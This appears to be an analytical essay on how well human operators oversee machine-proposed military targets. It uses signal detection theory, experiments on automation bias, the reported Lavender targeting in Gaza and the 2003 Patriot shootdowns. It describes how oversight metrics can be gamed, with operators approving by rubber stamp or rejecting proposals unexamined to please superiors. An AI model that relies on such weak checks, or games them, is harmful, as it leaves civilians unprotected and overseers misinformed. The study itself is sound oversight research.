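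Suppose Unit B's commander tells the operators to be much more suspicious, and their criterion drops from 1.8 to 0 while d′ stays at 1.1. They now override 71 of the 100 wrong proposals and about 262 of the 900 sound ones. The override rate rises from 2% to 33%, although the operators are no better at recognising a launcher than before. They stop about 60 more wrong proposals, but also about 250 more sound ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm the launchers would do if nobody attacked them.

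The OECS, an online encyclopaedia of cognitive science, uses a memory test to explain why d′ needs both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. A participant studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw this one" to each. That earns a perfect score, but so would saying "yes" to everything with no memory of the faces. Only a test that mixes in new faces can tell the two apart. A log from a reliable weapon system resembles the test without new faces. Nearly every proposal is sound, so an operator who approves everything is nearly always right. Conversely, an inquiry that examines only strikes known to have hit the wrong target may find out how operators came to approve wrong proposals, but not how often they stopped sound ones.

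Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who supervise AI in high-risk settings. They argue that oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, which include both inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can detect errors, and *response bias* is how readily the person reports an error given a certain amount of apparent evidence for one. Features of the task, the system and the person may affect either. They consider the theory straightforward to apply to inaccurate outputs, but applying it to unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness. By the same reasoning, a d′ for weapons operators has to be measured against a stated definition of a wrong proposal.

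*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that accept or reject recommendations, defines a hit as rejecting an error and a false alarm as rejecting a correct answer. It argues that a judge's accuracy can change because the judge gets better at telling errors from correct answers or because the judge becomes more suspicious, and that these causes call for opposite design changes. For Unit B, a sharper sensor might raise d′, while an order to be careful might only move the criterion.

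Software can also shift the criterion without anyone intending it. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no help, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who got recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present, while those who only explored the evidence kept about the same standard as people with no help. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their criterion did not differ. The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, and a "hit" meant finding a theme, so the experiment did not measure overrides. If the effect carries over to weapons, an operator who sees the software's label "launcher" beside an image would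 need less evidence to agree and more to object.

Fear of the consequences may have a similar effect. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing on human oversight from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because its recommendation might later prove correct. An operator who rejects a proposal and lets a launcher escape may have to explain it to a commander, whereas one who approves a wrong proposal can blame the software. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly as another influence.

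An operator can be sure that a proposal is wrong and still let it pass. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues: knowledge, the means to intervene, control over their own conduct (which fatigue can take away), and the motivation to do the job properly. The detection rate h counts only errors that the operator both noticed and acted on. Unit B would therefore have a low h if its reject button often failed, no matter how well its operators spotted errors.

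Fog can also distort d′. Suppose all 9 of Unit B's overrides of sound proposals were weather cancellations. The operators then never mistook a sound proposal for a wrong one, and leaving those 9 cases out makes f zero. The formula doesn't work for a rate of exactly 0% or 100%, because z is infinite there. The OECS describes a standard correction that replaces zero events with half an event. With that correction, d′ rises from 1.1 to about 2.0, so reclassifying 9 overrides makes the operators look almost twice as able.

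### When operators override often

A high override rate can result from careful scrutiny or from general distrust of the software. Suppose operators override 300 of 1,000 proposals in a month. In one possible case, the software is poor and 300 proposals are wrong. The operators catch 285 of them and also stop 15 sound ones. In another, the software is good and only 20 proposals are wrong, but the operators distrust it and stop 12 of those along with 288 sound ones. Fewer wrong proposals pass in the distrustful unit, 8 against 15, because its software makes fewer mistakes, but its operators also leave 288 launchers on the road.

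Operators can have good reasons to distrust the software. According to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, a study of pill-recognition software, both missed errors and false alarms reduce users' trust in an automated system, and misses usually reduce it more. A launcher that the weapon software fails to detect never becomes a proposal, so it enters neither e nor R. But an operator who sees it drive past unlabelled may trust the next proposal less and reject it even though it is sound.

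People who distrust a system don't always override it. The EDPS reports that pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX came to distrust an automatic system that sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. Because they had little information about it and inadequate training, they hesitated or struggled to override it in emergencies, and two aircraft crashed.

Rules can raise override rates too. The EU's AI Act, which does not cover military systems, requires that overseers of high-risk AI be made aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), warn that this focus could give companies a reason to design systems that encourage overseers to correct too much. A weapons unit would face a similar incentive if its superiors treated a low override rate as a sign of negligence. Its operators could satisfy those superiors by rejecting a few doubtful-looking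 proposals each week without examining any of them.

Many overrides have little to do with the software or the operator's opinion of it. A target may drive into a village after approval, the launcher may fail a self-test, or a friendly patrol may enter the area. Bad weather is harder to classify. Fog that hides the houses beside the road may lead operators to cancel sound proposals, which raises f, but it may also make the software mistake lorries for launchers, which raises e. The EDPS describes a civilian case of software failing in conditions it could not handle, a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. An override rate that doubles in winter could mean that the software is performing worse, that operators are cancelling more sound proposals, or both.

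Earlier filtering usually leaves operators with less to override, but it can raise the override rate. A headquarters might approve the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to its most experienced crew. That crew could reject a third of what it receives, even though the system as a whole is wrong far less often than that.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers reject or correct a model's outputs, but notes that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight. It also recommends that reviewers of the oversight process examine the reasons for rejection and individual cases. Even a random sample of 30 of the 300 overrides, with the sensor images attached, would help show whether the crews were correcting the software, doubting it or waiting for the fog to lift.

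### What to count and what to divide by

Two units with identical records can honestly report different rates. In the invented log, the 20 overrides were 8 rejections, 7 modifications and 5 aborts. Another 40 proposals lapsed, and the software proposed some vehicles more than once, so the 1,000 proposals concerned only 400 vehicles.

| What the unit counts | What it divides by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
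| All 20 overrides | All 1,000 proposals | 2.0% |
| 8 rejections | All 1,000 proposals | 0.8% |
| 8 rejections and 5 aborts | All 1,000 proposals | 1.3% |
| 20 overrides and 40 lapses | All 1,000 proposals | 6.0% |
| All 20 overrides | 960 proposals that operators acted on | 2.1% |
| 5 aborts | 952 approved engagements | 0.5% |
| 16 vehicles with at least one override | 400 vehicles | 4.0% |

The highest rate is more than ten times the lowest. None of the rates is wrong, since each measures something different, but a comparison of two units has to use the same row for both. The formula for R and the limit on h require the rate in the first row.

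Repeated proposals can badly distort an override rate. If a fire engine keeps passing behind trees, the software may lose track of it and propose it again each time it reappears. An operator who rejects it ten times adds ten overrides to the rate after making only one judgement. Counting by vehicle removes the repetition, but also hides cases where the operator rejected the fire engine nine times and approved it on the tenth.

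Modifications are hard to classify because the attack still goes ahead. If the system mistakes a fire engine for a launcher, and the operator accepts the identification but moves the aim point to spare a nearby house, the operator has overridden a wrong proposal without correcting the misidentification. Counting this as a detection would overstate how well the operator protects the people in the fire engine, but leaving modifications out would ignore the attempt to protect the family in the house. An investigator can record separately whether an override stopped the attack and whether it corrected the error.

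An operator may abort an engagement because something new happens, such as a bus coming round a bend, or to correct an error they let through at approval. Both appear in the log as an abort command. If an operator modifies an engagement and then aborts it, the two actions should count as one overridden proposal. Otherwise, the override rate, R, could in principle exceed 100%.

The override rate also depends on the system's mode. An operator with doubts can let a proposal lapse in approval mode but has to press a key to stop it in veto mode. The same hesitation therefore counts as a lapse in one system and an override in the other, so a veto-mode unit may have a higher override rate even if its operators are no more critical.

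Recording operators' reasons would settle some of these cases. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log what reviewers do to challenge or override an automated decision and what they considered in reaching their own. This takes an office reviewer a minute or two, but an operator with a missile in flight has no time to type, and may just pick the first reason on a drop-down menu. Someone could record the reasons after the engagement, but by then the operator knows the outcome, which may affect the explanation.

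### Two arguments from a low rate

If a minister argues that the system is right 98% of the time because operators changed or stopped only 2% of its proposals, the minister is assuming that operators override nearly all wrong proposals and very few sound ones. This is true in Unit A, where the system is right 98% of the time. In Units B and C the override rate is also 2%, but the system is right only 90% of the time.

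The premise can be tested. The earlier limit can be rearranged as e ≤ R / h, where e is the error rate, R is the override rate and h is the share of errors the unit catches. If a unit overrides 2% of proposals and can show that it catches at least 90% of errors, the error rate is at most about 2.2%. If it can show only that it catches at least a quarter, the error rate could be as high as 8%. Without such evidence, the argument easily becomes circular, because the official cites the low override rate to prove that the software is reliable and then cites the software's reliability to explain why operators rarely need to step in.

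The same 2% override rate supports the criticism that the operators are a rubber stamp only if far more than 2% of the proposals were wrong. If 10% were wrong, at least 80% of the errors passed, but if 2% were wrong, the operators may have caught every one. For civilian decisions, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* requires the human part to be active and not a token gesture or "rubber stamp", but a person can be active and still agree with the machine nearly every time.

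The EDPS describes a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool's recommendation, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias. Frequent agreement alone doesn't establish bias, because it would also be expected if the tool were usually right. Stronger evidence would be cases in which officers followed a score that contradicted the evidence in front of them.

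Even a high error rate does not quite prove the critic's case, because operators who studied every image would also have missed any errors that did not show on the screen.

An override rate of exactly zero requires both terms in the formula to be zero. This means that either none of the proposals was wrong or the operators caught none of the wrong ones, and that they never stopped a sound one. Over 1,000 engagements on a real road, fog, a jammed launcher or an approaching bus would probably have made them stop at least one sound proposal, so a unit that reports zero has more likely left its aborts out of the count.

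## What experiments show about people judging machine-proposed targets

Experimenters, unlike people reading a weapons log, know which advice is wrong, usually because they made it wrong on purpose. They can therefore count separately how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, which the override rate mixes together. But experiments are less realistic, because nobody is in danger and the "machine" is often a script.

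### Aids that pick out friends

Much of the older research concerns an identification aid mounted on a rifle. When the soldier points the rifle at someone, the aid sends out a coded query. If the person carries a working friendly transponder, it replies and the aid shows "friend". If no reply comes, the aid shows "unknown". A "friend" signal is nearly always right, but "unknown" can mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. A soldier who reads "unknown" as "enemy" is treating the lack of a reply as something like a machine-proposed target.

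A soldier should be more cautious about shooting at an "unknown" when one in three unknowns turns out to be a friend than when one in twenty does. In 2009 Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands tested whether people adjusted for this in a simulated version of the task. They told some participants how reliable the aid was and left others to work it out. The informed participants set their response bias, or readiness to shoot, closer to the level the aid's reliability justified. In 2011 Heather Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson put the reliability information on the display and found that the display's design affected how well people used the information.

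Explaining why an automated aid might make mistakes can also lead people to rely on it more than they should. In work published in 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had students look at slides of terrain and decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated detector. Students who saw the detector make mistakes came to distrust it, even when it was reliable. When the researchers explained why it might err, students trusted it and relied on it more, including in cases where this was unwarranted.

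Hollands reported something similar from later Canadian work on a device that marks possible targets for a soldier. Such a device can be biased towards marking too much or too little. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, he said that participants who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. They also detected targets much better with the device than without it, whichever way it was biased. The article concludes that the device helped most when soldiers knew how far to trust it, but Hollands's statement doesn't establish this, because following the bias more closely would make informed users worse at identifying targets wherever the bias was mistaken.

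Aids of this kind seem to help overall. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, compared the query-and-reply method with a system that shows soldiers where friendly forces are. Participants in their simulated infantry engagements did better with support. In a live-fire study, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), twelve American military police soldiers shot at targets while wearing goggles that let through varying amounts of light. The aid's reliability made no significant difference to how many threats they missed, and the aid did not slow them down to any practical extent. With twelve participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

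### A robot that guesses

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to worthless advice. They gave 135 undergraduates a simulated drone mission with 12 destinations. At each one, the student saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its own answer, and the student answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

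The robot had not analysed any of the pictures. It agreed with the student on half the trials and disagreed on the other half, whether or not the student was right. Students could take as long as they liked over each answer but never found out if it was correct.

Students kept their answer 98.8% of the time when the robot agreed, but reversed it 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but after a disagreement only 53.8% of their final answers were. The researchers repeated the experiment online with 423 American adults, who reversed 67.3% of their answers when a robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3% after a disagreement, below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy can fall that low because a robot that contradicts a right answer must be wrong, so someone who is right 65% of the time and reverses every answer would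 end up right only 35% of the time.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how often people accepted right and wrong advice. If the students' first answers were as accurate on the disagreement trials as overall, they accepted about 53% of the wrong advice and 72% of the right advice. The same calculation for the online group gives 70% of the wrong advice and 62% of the right advice. But in both experiments people were more willing to give up a wrong answer than a right one, so the assumption probably fails for the online group.

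Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust and suggest that participants might have noticed that a robot which disagreed half the time was faulty, but 12 trials gave them little chance to do so. A student who was right 72% of the time and a robot that was right 80% of the time, independently of each other, would agree on about 63% of trials. In about a quarter of 12-trial sessions, they would agree six times or fewer, so six disagreements are weak evidence that the robot is guessing. A student who believed the robot was right 80% of the time would also be right to give way, because the robot would be more accurate. Participants rated the robots as intelligent, and those who rated them more highly gave way more often.

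The participants also had nothing to check the robot's advice against. The symbol had disappeared before the robot spoke, so they could not scrutinise the advice, in the sense used here, however long they looked at the photograph. The experiment is therefore better evidence about operators who cannot see whether a vehicle is a launcher than about operators who could see this but don't look.

The robot's appearance made little difference in the online experiment. People gave way 67.9% of the time to the talking humanoid and 65.1% of the time to a machine that displayed its advice in a text box, which looks more like a weapons console. People were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they resisted advice to kill somewhat more than advice to hold fire.

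People can sound far more sceptical of a machine when they describe their attitude to it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, one participant wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and nobody who received the robot's advice mentioned following it blindly. Those participants faced moral dilemmas rather than identification tasks, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But an operator saying they don't trust the software is weak evidence about how often they approve its mistakes.

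### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In the largest experiment, a 2022 survey reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary, based on the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

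Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% among those with some, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

Some switches, however, correct a wrong answer. Among people who did badly in practice, switches that changed whether an answer was correct were improvements around half the time for those with little AI background, and nearly 70% of the time for those with the most. The overall switching rate has the same weakness as the override rate, because it combines good decisions with bad ones.

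Most participants also had little skill to rely on. With no time limit, they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have produced 2.5. A person who barely does better than chance has good reason to take the advice of a system described as tested. An operator who has trained for months on vehicle silhouettes has more skill to rely on.

*What is Human in Judgment?* gave the same test to people closer to that operator, 236 West Point cadets, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. When an AI gave wrong advice on the easier rounds, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the survey group, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

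The study also gives lower rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, which it describes as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, and the design would have produced about that many easier rounds (roughly 524) with AI advice of any kind. The lower rates therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to accept.

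The study reports algorithm aversion, its term for rejecting right advice, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, again as a share of all these rounds. The AI was right in only about half of them, so if the cadets' figure counted only rejections of right advice, they would have rejected it nearly nine times out of ten. The count probably also includes people who already had the right answer and didn't need to switch, so it should not be read as a false override rate. As a real-world example of this error, the study cites the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew, it says, rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of the airliner.

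A fair comparison of the cadets with Holbrook and colleagues' participants uses the share of right first answers that people gave up, because wrong advice can only change a right answer into a wrong one. During practice, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If they were about as accurate in the timed rounds, the cadets gave up about 11% of their right answers and the public about 35%.

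| Experiment | Participants | Time for first answer | Right answers abandoned after wrong advice | Wrong answers abandoned after right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, laboratory | 135 undergraduates | No limit | About 53% | About 72% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, online | 423 US adults | No limit | About 70% | About 62% |
| *What is Human in Judgment?*, cadets | 236 cadets | 10 or 7 seconds | About 11% | No usable figure |
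| *What is Human in Judgment?*, public | 702 young adults | 10 or 7 seconds | About 35% | No usable figure |

All the percentages in the table are estimates based on the assumptions above. The advice was right about half the time in every row. The time limit cannot explain the wide range, since the people with unlimited time deferred to the advice most often. A likelier reason is that people judging aircraft had a guide to the relevant features, while those in the drone task had only their memory.

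The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain why cadets did better than the public, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were surveyed three years after the public, when AI tools had become much more common, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five measures skill only crudely.

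Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The advice was equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so the cadets were responding to a description unrelated to the advice's accuracy. That was reasonable, since they had no way of knowing this. The researchers take the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but it is less reassuring than they suggest, because a manufacturer's description of a weapon system could change how often operators override it even if the description is wrong.

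### When wrong proposals are rare

In the drone and aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. People behave differently when errors are rare, as they would be in any system an army kept in service.

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for a particular kind of object. People missed few of the objects when half of the pictures contained one. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed a share several times as large and gave up searching sooner. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and others later found it in newly trained airport baggage screeners.

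For an operator who checks proposals, the rare object is the wrong proposal. If better software makes wrong proposals rarer, the operator may catch a smaller share of them and decide faster. Wolfe later attributed much of the effect to an upward shift in the criterion. In an invented example of such a shift over 1,000 proposals, the operator's ability to tell wrong proposals from sound ones stays the same, with d′ at 2.

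| | Half of proposals wrong | 2% wrong, higher criterion | 2% wrong, highest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion, c | 0 | 1 | 1.95 |
| Detection rate, h | 84% | 50% | 17% |
| False override rate, f | 16% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Wrong proposals that pass | 79 | 10 | 17 |
| Sound proposals stopped | 79 | 22 | 2 |
| Override rate, R | 50% | 3.2% | 0.5% |

Far fewer wrong proposals pass with the better software, even though the operator catches a smaller share of them, so the low-prevalence effect is not an argument for worse software. But an operator who caught 84% of errors in a test full of errors may catch a smaller share in service if errors are rarer there.

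The last column shows the decisions of an operator who tries to be right as often as possible and counts both kinds of mistake equally. With 980 sound proposals and only 20 wrong ones, stopping even a small share of the sound ones can add more mistakes than catching wrong ones removes. This operator therefore makes only 19 mistakes in total, compared with 32 in the middle column, but lets through 17 wrong attacks instead of 10. Whether that is better depends on how much worse it is to attack a fire engine than to let a launcher go. A unit that assesses operators by how often they are right gives them a reason to decide more like the operator in the last column.

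A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?*, similarly found that people consistently made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is not quite the same effect, because although the rarity of errors may have made people less watchful, an aid that visibly gets worse also reminds them to check.

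Habit may add to the problem. In the Sustained Attention to Response Task, a standard laboratory test, participants press a key for nearly every item but must hold back for a rare exception, which they often fail to do. Wilson, Head and Helton, in *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task*, adapted this test to study whether people can stop themselves from firing when a non-target appears. An operator who has approved 49 sound proposals in a row might press "approve" on an unsound fiftieth out of habit and realise the mistake half a second later. Because the operator would have failed to stop a movement, not to recognise the target, better training in vehicle recognition would not help, but a console that moves the "approve" button each time might.

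### Less time to look

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, argued in 2004 that time pressure worsens automation bias, because a deadline leaves people even less time to look for evidence against the computer's solution. She advised against high levels of automation in time-critical work with changing conditions, such as military command and control, because no decision aid there can be perfectly reliable.

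The aircraft survey provides only indirect evidence on time pressure, and it doesn't show how much more wrong advice people would accept if they had seven seconds instead of ten to check it. Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch answers after advice from an AI in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed less time, hid more of the aircraft and always came last, and any of these differences could have caused the increase. The figure also combines switches to right and wrong answers. In addition, the time limit applied to the first identification, before the advice appeared.

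Even an unbiased operator would accept more wrong proposals when rushed. Suppose 98% of a system's proposals are sound, so the odds that any one of them is sound are 49 to 1. The operator looks at a proposed vehicle and thinks it is a fire engine. If the operator has time for a careful look that is right 99% of the time, that observation counts 99 to 1 against the proposal. The combined odds are then about 2 to 1 that the proposal is wrong, so the operator should reject it.

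Now suppose the operator has time only for a glance, which is right 85% of the time. Seeing a fire engine then counts less than 6 to 1 against the proposal, so the odds are still more than 8 to 1 that the software is right and the operator has misread the picture. An operator who wants only to be right as often as possible should approve the proposal. This calculation assumes that the software and the operator make mistakes independently. It also leaves out the harm that each mistake would do, and an operator who gives enough weight to the people in the fire engine would still reject the proposal or ask for more time.

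More time helps only if the operator can use it to get better evidence, which is why unlimited time did so little good in the drone experiment. Holbrook and colleagues suggest other measures, such as making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. They had not tested either measure with decisions to kill. The experiments with enforced waiting, which are relevant to proposals for a minimum decision time, come from other fields.

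### From the laboratory to the console

In the drone and aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. At a weapons console the proposal usually comes first, so the operator may never form an independent view, which could make wrong proposals harder to catch. In the X-ray experiments by van Maanen and colleagues, the advice came with the picture, which is closer to how a console presents it. Participants in those experiments accepted about a quarter of the wrong advice.

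The participants also had to respond in every round, as in approval mode. In veto mode an operator can let an attack through by doing nothing, and these results provide little evidence of how often that would happen. The West Point study could not measure what people miss when the software raises no alert, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice.

None of the advice in the drone and aircraft experiments came from a working AI system, so improvements in image recognition have not made the results out of date, but changes in people's expectations of AI may have. Someone who took the aircraft test in 2022 had less experience of AI tools than a new operator has today. The cadets, the most recent group, were more enthusiastic about AI than the public and also more worried about its dangers.

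It is unclear which way the simulated stakes affect the results. An operator who might kill a family has a stronger reason to check than a student earning course credit, but also more to fear from letting a launcher escape. Holbrook and colleagues showed pictures of civilians and of drone strike damage to participants, who reported taking the task seriously. The researchers still say that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and that others should repeat the work with trained personnel.

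Experiments use unrealistically high error rates partly because realistic ones would take too much time and money. If 2% of proposals are wrong, a participant has to judge about 1,000 of them to see 20 errors. At 15 seconds each, that takes more than four hours, whereas the cadets typically finished their survey in 12 minutes. In a 12-trial experiment with the same error rate, most participants would see no wrong advice.

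## Reported review times and approvals in military operations

Real operations produce far more proposals than experiments do, so even accurate software will make many wrong ones. Because outsiders rarely see the logs, the figures in public debate come from officers who spoke to journalists, from official statements and from inquiries into accidents. These figures measure different steps leading to an attack.

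### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known review time comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published that April with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war described software called Lavender. They said it rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and people who scored above a threshold became potential targets. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people.

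One of the six, a senior officer whom the magazine calls B., said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens every day. In that time he checked only that the target was a man, which he could tell from the target's voice. The armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list meant that the software had probably made a mistake. If the target was male, B. had permission to bomb, subject to a check of the expected harm to civilians. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

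The 20 seconds therefore covers only the stage in which an officer accepted or refused a person as a target. It leaves out the estimate of civilian harm, the choice of weapon and the wait until tracking software reported the target at home. B. didn't say when the 20 seconds began, so it's unclear whether the figure includes the time it took to open a file and find a recording. Elsewhere in the investigation he says that a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds". He was speaking from memory, and 20 seconds is probably a round number.

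One officer's estimate doesn't show how much review times varied. Other officers may have taken five seconds or five minutes, and B. may have needed longer when a recording was poor. His times probably also changed, because he said that officers made fuller checks at first and dropped them once the software seemed to be right most of the time. The evidence is stronger for what officers checked than for how long they took. The magazine attributes to its sources in general the claim that officers had to confirm only the sex of a suspected junior militant, but the 20-second figure comes from one person.

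+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up from later the same month, repeats the figure without that qualification. It says that "intelligence officers" admitted to spending only 20 seconds on individual strikes. Anyone who read just the follow-up would think that several people had independently given the same time.

It is also unclear how long the practice lasted. According to the investigation, the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. But another officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. If both are right, the periods barely overlap. Other officers describe a longer campaign, and without dated records nobody outside the army can say how many targets received the 20-second check.

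### What a check for men could catch

The reported 10% error rate is better supported than the reported review time. Before the army approved the automatic use of the lists, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred targets and found that Lavender had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone would put the true error rate between about 7% and 13%.

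The sample may not represent later targets, because an error rate measured with one threshold and one definition of an operative doesn't apply to another. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold, which would normally bring in more people with weaker links to Hamas. The definition of an operative also changed, and when it was broad, the software marked police officers and civil defence workers.

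Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* calls the same figure a 10% false positive rate, but a false positive rate is the share of all non-militants whom the software marks. If 3,700 of 37,000 marked people were not militants, they would be 10% of the people marked, which is the system error rate, e, but less than 0.2% of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.

B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Checking that the target is a man cannot catch these mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and 10 of those 100 mark women (the number of women is invented). An officer who does the check perfectly overrides those 10 proposals and approves the other 90 wrong ones. Listening to each voice for ten minutes would give the same result. The check counts as scrutiny for the 10 women, since it could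 change the decision, but not for the 90 men.

The investigation doesn't report how many targets officers refused, so nobody can calculate an override rate from it. B.'s remark about adding no value suggests that refusals were rare, but 1% and 5% could both seem rare to someone doing dozens of checks a day. A count of refusals would have let readers put an upper limit on the share of errors officers caught, since that share can't exceed the override rate divided by the reported error rate. The override rates below are invented.

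| Override rate | Overrides per 1,000 proposals | Largest possible share of errors caught | Fewest wrong proposals that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 90 |
| 5% | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| 15% | 150 | 100% | 0 |

An override rate of 15% is too high to rule anything out by itself, so the reasons for the overrides matter. Officers in Gaza also had to hold back attacks that would have killed more civilians than the army's current limit allowed. B. said that when the army cut this limit from 15 civilians to five, attacks became very difficult because officers couldn't bomb a house if the whole family was at home. If 140 of the 150 overrides were made because of the civilian limit, at most 10 corrected a mistaken identity. An army could therefore report a high override rate, and have spared many families, even though its officers hardly ever questioned whether the target was a militant.

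### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told *The Guardian* that it doesn't use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and any further restrictions. They also require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

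Some of the army's reply is compatible with what the officers said, because it describes the army's rules and they describe what they did in particular weeks. Requiring an independent examination doesn't show how thorough the examination was, and a form might record the 20 seconds B. spent on a voice recording as an examination by an analyst.

The two accounts contradict each other on whether the software predicts who is a militant. +972 Magazine relies on anonymous officers, but it also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that staff rank the results and set the threshold. He also insisted that people make the final decisions. He was talking about an operation in 2021, so the lecture doesn't establish how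 officers worked in late 2023, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army's tools do not try to predict who is a terrorist.

*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris that compares the two accounts, notes that the army doesn't seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the army gives full access to its systems. The army could have answered part of the allegation without giving that access by publishing how long its analysts took to review proposed targets and how many they refused, but its reply to *The Guardian* includes neither figure.

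### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic identification query and got no reply. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

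The crew had that minute available but may have decided sooner. A minute was long enough to send the query, but they got no reply, which left them in much the same position as the soldiers in the rifle experiments who saw "unknown".

The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. More time would have helped by providing new evidence, even if the crew had thought no harder about the evidence they already had. But they could not know that, and if a real missile had been coming, they could have died waiting. The board also found that their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

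In April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. In the usual account, the launchers were on standby, but the system was still set to engage automatically. When what looked like a ballistic missile appeared on the screen, the crew received an order to bring the launchers to ready. Once they did, the system fired without anyone approving the target.

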